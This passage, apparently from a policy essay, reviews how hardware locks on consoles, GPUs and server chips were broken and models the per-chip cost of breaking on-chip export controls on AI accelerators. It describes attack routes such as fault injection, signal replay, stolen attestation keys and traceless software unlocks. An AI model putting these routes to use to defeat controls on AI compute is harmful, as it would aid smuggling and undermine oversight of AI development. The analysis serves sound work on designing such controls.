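| Signed GeForce firmware (2014) | Almost 9 years, apparently only for swapping signed versions | Two forum members | A free program | None known | Another model's firmware |
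| PlayStation 3 signing key (2006) | 4 years | One research group | Almost nothing | Very difficult | Altered software |
| Nintendo Switch boot ROM (2017) | Nearly 14 months | Two small groups, separately | Almost nothing | None | Little, except through online play |
| Xbox One boot ROM (2013) | Over 12 years | One researcher, millions of restarts | Added hardware and many restarts | None | Added hardware |
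| CMP 170HX memory, by software (2021) | Under 5 years | One developer | A free program | None known | None after restoring the driver |
| CMP 170HX fuses, physically (2021) | 5 years 2 months | One engineer, a board costing $8–10 | Soldering, 1–48 hours, risk of ruin | None known | Solder marks, permanent record |
| Tesla heated seats | Unclear | Four researchers, about $100 of parts | Soldering on each car | Yes, by requiring a signature | Signs of soldering |
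| Attestation keys in Intel and AMD servers | New breaks almost every year | University teams, under $1,000 of equipment in 2025 | Work on each machine | Often, but not for the 2025 physical attacks | Sometimes none |
| IBM 4758 enclosure | No break in 5 years | Anderson's group tried and failed | – | – | – |
| Intel On Demand | No public break | No known serious attempt | – | – | – |
| Nvidia A800, H800 and H20 | No public break | Unknown | – | – | – |

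Twelve of the fifteen broken locks have a usable date. Six were broken within 14 months of the product going on sale, five of them within about three months, and the other six took four years or more. The locks broken early mostly blocked features that many owners wanted at once, such as faster games or more income from mining. Few people attacked three of the later ones, the card-sharing lock and both locks on the CMP 170HX, for most of the time before they were broken.

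Eleven of the fifteen breaks were class breaks, which cost almost nothing to repeat. Eight would leave no trace on the chip or card for an inspector to find once the owner had restored the original software or settings.

### How the locks failed

The locks most often failed because they depended on a computer that the owner controlled. Motherboards could turn on the spare cores in AMD's processors, early HD 6950 cards took their limit from replaceable firmware, and Nvidia's driver relied on whatever the owner's computer reported about itself. The revised mining limiter also loosely fits this pattern, because the owner chose the program that the limiter had to classify.

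Moving the check to separate hardware doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A commenter on the forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* notes that a separate guard chip has to send the GPU a signal permitting it to run. An attacker could record that signal and replay it, unless a circuit inside the GPU can tell an old signal from a fresh one. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's guard processor would encrypt and authenticate the AI chip's data. That might prevent this attack.

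Vendors also undid their own locks by mistake. Intel shipped Alder Lake chips without burning the fuses it had described, and Nvidia signed and released a driver without the mining limit. Sony reused a number that should have been random for each signature, which exposed the PlayStation 3's signing key. Each update to a control is another chance for such a mistake, so the risk grows the longer a vendor has to maintain it. If we guess that one signed release in 200 contains a serious error, a vendor issuing one release a month would have about a 26% chance of at least one serious error in five years.

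Stolen keys have caused fewer failures so far. What a thief can do with a key depends on its purpose. Schneier's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* discusses a claim by fail0verflow, the group that broke the PlayStation 3, to have obtained the newer console's root keys. These would let people decrypt its firmware and search it for flaws, but would not by themselves let anyone sign altered code. An attestation key would be more useful to a smuggler. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Intel attestation key can make even another maker's processor pass as protected by Intel's technology.

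Flaws in code that nobody can update are rarer, but they do the most damage. The boot ROM flaw in the Nintendo Switch affected every console made by the time it was disclosed, and AMD's first SEV-SNP processors also had a boot ROM flaw. Cisco could protect products it had already sold only because its customers wanted the fix.

Physical attacks are older than cryptographic locks. Prado describes how some unlicensed cartridges for Nintendo's early consoles used a voltage spike to shut down the lockout chip before it could stop the game. More precise forms of fault injection later defeated the Xbox 360, the Xbox One, Tesla's touchscreen computer and the fuse lock on the CMP 170HX. The equipment for the Tesla and CMP 170HX attacks cost $100 or less, so a designer can't rely on the price of tools to keep attackers away.

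Finally, vendors stop maintaining locks. Nvidia dropped its virtual-machine check after defending it for seven years, and Intel closed On Demand. HardverFokusz.hu's *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját* (2026) reports that Kate told Nvidia about the weakness in the CMP 170HX before publishing it, but Nvidia has not announced a fix.

One remedy would be to let the vendor earn continuing income from the lock. A commenter under the forum post suggests that Nvidia rent out GPUs and charge for permission to run each batch of operations. Nvidia would then lose money whenever somebody bypassed the lock, so it would have its own reason to keep repairing it.

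The locks that held all did their checking inside a chip or a sealed module. Examples include AMD's later processors and graphics cards, Intel's fused AVX-512, Tesla's signed settings and, apparently, the signature check on Nvidia's recent graphics cards.

Some of the CMP 170HX's restrictions also remained after the memory limit was removed. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* reports a benchmark in which the software-unlocked cards still ran 8-bit integer arithmetic, which many programs use to run finished AI models, 3.7 times slower than half precision, and the link to the computer was as slow as before. Kate's physical method also made faster connections possible, according to HardverFokusz.hu, though they can take extra work on the board.

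### What a break costs per chip

Suppose that a buyer wants N working chips, each with a price of V, and has to spend F once to find a way of unlocking them. Each attempt costs m in work and parts, and ruins the chip with probability q. For every chip that survives, the buyer has to purchase and work on an average of 1/(1 − q) chips, which costs (V + m)/(1 − q). Subtracting V, which the buyer would have paid anyway for a chip without a lock, and adding a share of F gives:

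extra cost per working chip = F/N + (m + qV)/(1 − q)

The figures in the next table are illustrative. They assume 10,000 chips at $30,000 each.

| Type of break | F | m | q | Extra cost per chip | Share of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, works on every chip | $1 million | $1 | 0 | $101 | 0.3% |
| Software, harder to find | $10 million | $1 | 0 | $1,001 | 3% |
| Physical, quick | $1 million | $50 | 10% | $3,490 | 12% |
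| Physical, slow and skilled | $1 million | $5,000 | 10% | $8,990 | 30% |
| Physical, often ruins the chip | $1 million | $50 | 30% | $13,030 | 43% |
| Physical, ruins half the chips | $1 million | $50 | 50% | $30,200 | 101% |

Making a software break ten times harder to find adds only $900 per chip, because the buyer spreads the cost over 10,000 chips. Almost all of the $3,490 in the third row is the cost of replacing ruined chips, since the work itself costs about $56 per working chip. A designer who wants to raise the attacker's costs should therefore put less effort into hiding flaws and more into ensuring that no single flaw unlocks every chip.

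The cost gap between the two methods widens as the number of chips grows. Unlocking 1,000 chips would cost about $1 million by software and $4.4 million by the quick physical method. Unlocking 100,000 would cost $1.1 million by software and $340 million by the physical method. The physical method comes close to meeting Rohlf's goal of a cost that rises in proportion to the number of chips, but the software method falls far short of it.

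The difference grows further if somebody publishes the method, as Munikote and Kate both did, because F then falls to zero for everyone else. The software unlock then costs $1 per chip, even for a buyer with only ten, while the physical one still costs about $3,390.

But having to break each chip separately may not deter people from doing it. In one smuggling deal, a broker sold chips for $50,000 each. If a buyer would pay that much for an unlocked chip that cost $30,000 with its lock, the quick physical method would stay profitable until it ruined about four chips in ten.

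The formula leaves out delay and the risk of punishment. A buyer who waits 18 months for somebody to find a way to break the control loses half of an accelerator's assumed three-year life. The risk of punishment matters to a cloud company in Japan but hardly at all to a laboratory working for its own government.

### Making failed attempts expensive

A lock's designer can raise q by requiring the attacker to succeed many times on the same chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* observes that an attacker normally has to succeed only once. With thousands of security blocks, the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. If the attack on each block had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the chip, attacking 10,000 blocks would ruin about 63% of chips and, in the illustration, add about $51,800 to the cost of each working chip. If the chance were one in 100,000, the attacker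 would lose under 10% of the chips and the added cost would be about $3,300.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much damage an attack does, which nobody has measured because nobody has built the blocks. It also assumes that the attacker must defeat each block separately. A design flaw shared by all of them would bring the cost back down towards the software figure.

Ansari doubts that the blocks can be as small as Petrie plans once they include circuits to detect disturbances and to hide how power use varies with the secret. The extra size looks manageable, because 10,000 blocks at five times the planned size would still use only about 2.5% of an H100's transistors.

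An attacker whose fault injection fails usually loses only time, as happened on the Xbox One and the CMP 170HX. A chip could make failure worse for the attacker by destroying its keys or itself when it detects an attack.

Such a chip could also destroy itself when nobody was attacking it. According to the forum post, the self-destruct mechanism is easy to build, but it is hard to work out when to trigger it. If a data centre's air conditioning fails, the heat might set it off. A narrower trigger would give an attacker more room to experiment. An enemy could also cause false alarms by sabotaging the cooling, and the owner might abandon the protection after replacing all the chips a few times.

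If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, the annual loss across a million chips worth $30,000 each would be $30 million. A single cooling failure that set off the mechanism throughout a site with 10,000 of these chips would cost $300 million. The post also describes a problem with repairs. If a sealed box opens only to a valid key and the key reader's power supply fails, nobody can open the box to fix it.

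A chip could instead lock itself until its maker or an inspector reset it. Spread over three years, a $30,000 chip costs about $190 a week, so a false alarm that locked an honest owner's chip for a week would cost far less than losing the chip. A smuggler could not safely send the chip in for a reset, so the lock would be almost as bad as destruction. In the cost model, q would stay high for the smuggler and fall almost to zero for the honest owner.

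The office that reset locked chips would be a target for bribery and forged documents, and a state could try to reverse the lock in its own laboratories. A cooling failure that locked 10,000 chips at once would still stop a business for days. But these harms are limited, so the companies that would have to buy the chips would accept a reversible lock more readily than a permanent one.

The forum post proposes instead keeping the chips in a guarded place, assuming that a thief would need months to make them useful. The protection would then only have to slow an attacker down, technicians could open the boxes for repairs, and cameras or guards would notice a theft. The post suggests that several parties could monitor a shared site. This could work for a treaty or a trusted cloud company, but it would not help with chips that smugglers divert before they reach the site.

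### Cases missing from the record

When somebody breaks a lock quietly, outsiders still think it works. The benchmark of unlocked CMP 170HX cards dates from July 2026, and its author had rented eight of them. The first news reports of the unlock came in August, so somebody was renting out unlocked cards before the press noticed. Two groups found the Nintendo Switch flaw separately, so others may have found it too and said nothing. Nobody has established whether Lapsus$ sold its bypass of the mining limiter.

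The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long the locks lasted. The overestimate is probably largest for export chips, whose owners have the most reason to keep an unlock secret.

The opposite bias is that the table over-represents locks that failed, because journalists write about unlocks that work and not about locks that hold. Almost every cheaper version of a chip has parts that its maker disabled. Even the A100 and the H100 ship with some processor blocks switched off, and no public account describes an owner restoring them. Six of the twelve dated breaks came within 14 months, but this doesn't mean that a new lock has a 50% chance of failing that soon.

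Comparisons within a single product are more reliable, because the same people wanted the feature and only the lock differed. The Radeon cards and Tesla's cars both support putting a check inside a chip, because limits set in silicon or protected by a signature survived when other limits on the same product were broken. On the CMP 170HX, though, the fuses lasted only about four months longer than the memory limit, so a fuse may add little time when owners badly want the feature it disables.

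### How AI chips differ from consoles and gaming cards

The people who unlocked consumer hardware had little money and modest goals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that secretly evading an AI control could bring significant economic or military advantages, so protection against tampering may need to be unusually reliable. A company that stood to gain about $180 million by restoring 10,000 H20s could afford to spend many times the $1 million assumed in the illustration for finding a break.

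Well-funded attackers could also use methods that no hobbyist has tried. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a hidden weakness inserted while a chip is designed, manufactured or packaged. It would affect a whole production run, so it would amount to a class break prepared in advance. Ansari also quotes RAND's finding that the security features of chips like the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

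The high price of AI chips makes an unlock worth more, but it also makes each failure more expensive. Suppose a physical method cost $100 per attempt and ruined one chip in ten. On a mining card bought for $250, it would add about $140 per working card, against a gain in resale value of $1,000 or more. On a $30,000 chip, it would add over $3,400, nearly all of it from ruined chips. Methods that hobbyists found worthwhile on surplus cards might therefore not be worth using on new accelerators, unless somebody first practised on cheap or broken ones, which China's repair firms would have plenty of.

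Large training runs also need reliable chips. Someone with a single unlocked card would hardly notice one crash a year, but in a cluster of 10,000 chips that each crashed once a year, a chip would fail about every 53 minutes. The developer could save progress often and restart, but would lose time at each failure. This need for reliability helps the defender against methods that alter the power supply or turn on parts that may be defective, as with the Phenom II cores, but not against a software unlock that leaves the hardware unchanged.

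AI chips also sit in large sites, which are much easier to find than a games console in a bedroom. Ten thousand chips draw several megawatts, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But American inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in China. Developers may also need large sites less than before. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. The largest models need far more computing power, and it is unclear whether this method can scale to match them.

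Owners' dependence on updates gives on-chip controls only a limited advantage. The security module that CNAS proposes would, in principle, force owners to accept each fix. But owners of smuggled chips in China already manage without Nvidia's support, and an unofficial driver has started to replace part of Nvidia's software.

The strongest argument against treating old unlocks as a forecast is that vendors built few of those locks to resist a determined owner. AMD wanted to sell a cheap processor, and Nvidia wanted to discourage miners for a while. Microsoft did design the Xbox One to resist its owner, and the console's start-up code went unbroken for over 12 years. An AI control designed with the same care should do better than the typical lock in the table. But Microsoft had learned from its two earlier consoles, both of which hackers broke, and a government would want its control to work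 the first time.

### How strong the control has to be

CNAS cites existing products to argue that on-chip controls are practical. iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google checks remotely that the chips in its data centres are intact, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These examples show that the technology works, but the attacker differs between them. Google owns the chips it checks, so its attackers are outsiders. A cheating player owns the computer but has little money at stake. Even so, researchers extracted secrets from AMD's version of that security feature with about $200 of parts.

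The iPhone is a better comparison, because police forces and intelligence agencies have paid to get into phones designed to keep out whoever is holding them. The full CNAS report reviews the track record of similar technology, and Rohlf commends its examples. He describes the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys, as a counter-example that has largely held up. Apple's start-up code has held up less well. Several older generations of iPhone have a boot ROM flaw, checkm8, that Apple cannot patch.

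The iPhone does not reassure Rohlf, because he expects an export control to face attackers with far more to spend. He concludes that a control must be nearly perfect to have long-term value, and that governments should assume an adversary will find and use any flaw in it.

CNAS proposes using on-chip controls first where owners are unlikely to attack them, then selling to riskier places as the chips' security features improve. It also recommends a public prize for finding flaws in today's AI chips, which would provide some of the missing evidence about untested locks. The prize would attract researchers who want recognition and a legal income, but a state laboratory would keep any flaw it found secret.

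Rohlf's demand for near perfection is right for anything shared by every chip, such as the boot ROM or a signing key, because one error there can defeat the control on all of them. For the rest of the design it seems too strict, given his own argument that an adversary will take the shortest path to computing power, which makes a control useless unless every capable chip has it. By the same reasoning, a control only has to be as hard to defeat as the next-cheapest route. If a smuggled chip without the control costs $50,000 and one with it costs $30,000, an unlock that adds $25,000 brings the second chip to $55,000, and the buyer will choose the chip without the control, just as if the lock were unbreakable.

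By the same reasoning, a strong control achieves little while other ways to get computing power stay cheap. Older chips without the control will remain in use for years, and Chinese companies can rent chips or buy Chinese ones. The control might even add to these alternatives. CSIS warns that the more closely buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the easier it will be for foreign competitors to sell chips that seem politically safer.

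Ansari sets a different, lower standard for controls, which depends on the attacker. For companies and well-funded criminals, a control only needs to make cheating more expensive than complying. If the attacker is a state, the control only needs to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, which inspectors could find by examining the chips, cutting open a sample of them or noticing inconsistencies in a register. The argument depends on the claim that even states could not afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time.

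But the quick physical method in the illustration would cost $35 million for 10,000 chips, which is about a tenth of the price of the chips and well within a state's budget. Because cost alone won't stop a state, evidence of tampering becomes more important. That evidence may be missing, since most of the breaks in the table and at least one of the 2025 attacks on server processors leave no trace.

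Tamper evidence also needs an inspector who can reach the chip. Two countries that had agreed to limit AI training could let each other's inspectors open a random sample of chips, and a government that tampered with its own chips would risk discovery. Inspectors never see a chip smuggled past export controls, so marks on its package make no difference. Ansari writes mainly about treaties, where the approach is sound. On chips that might end up in a country that refuses inspections, a control has to keep working, or stop the chip from working, without anyone looking at it.
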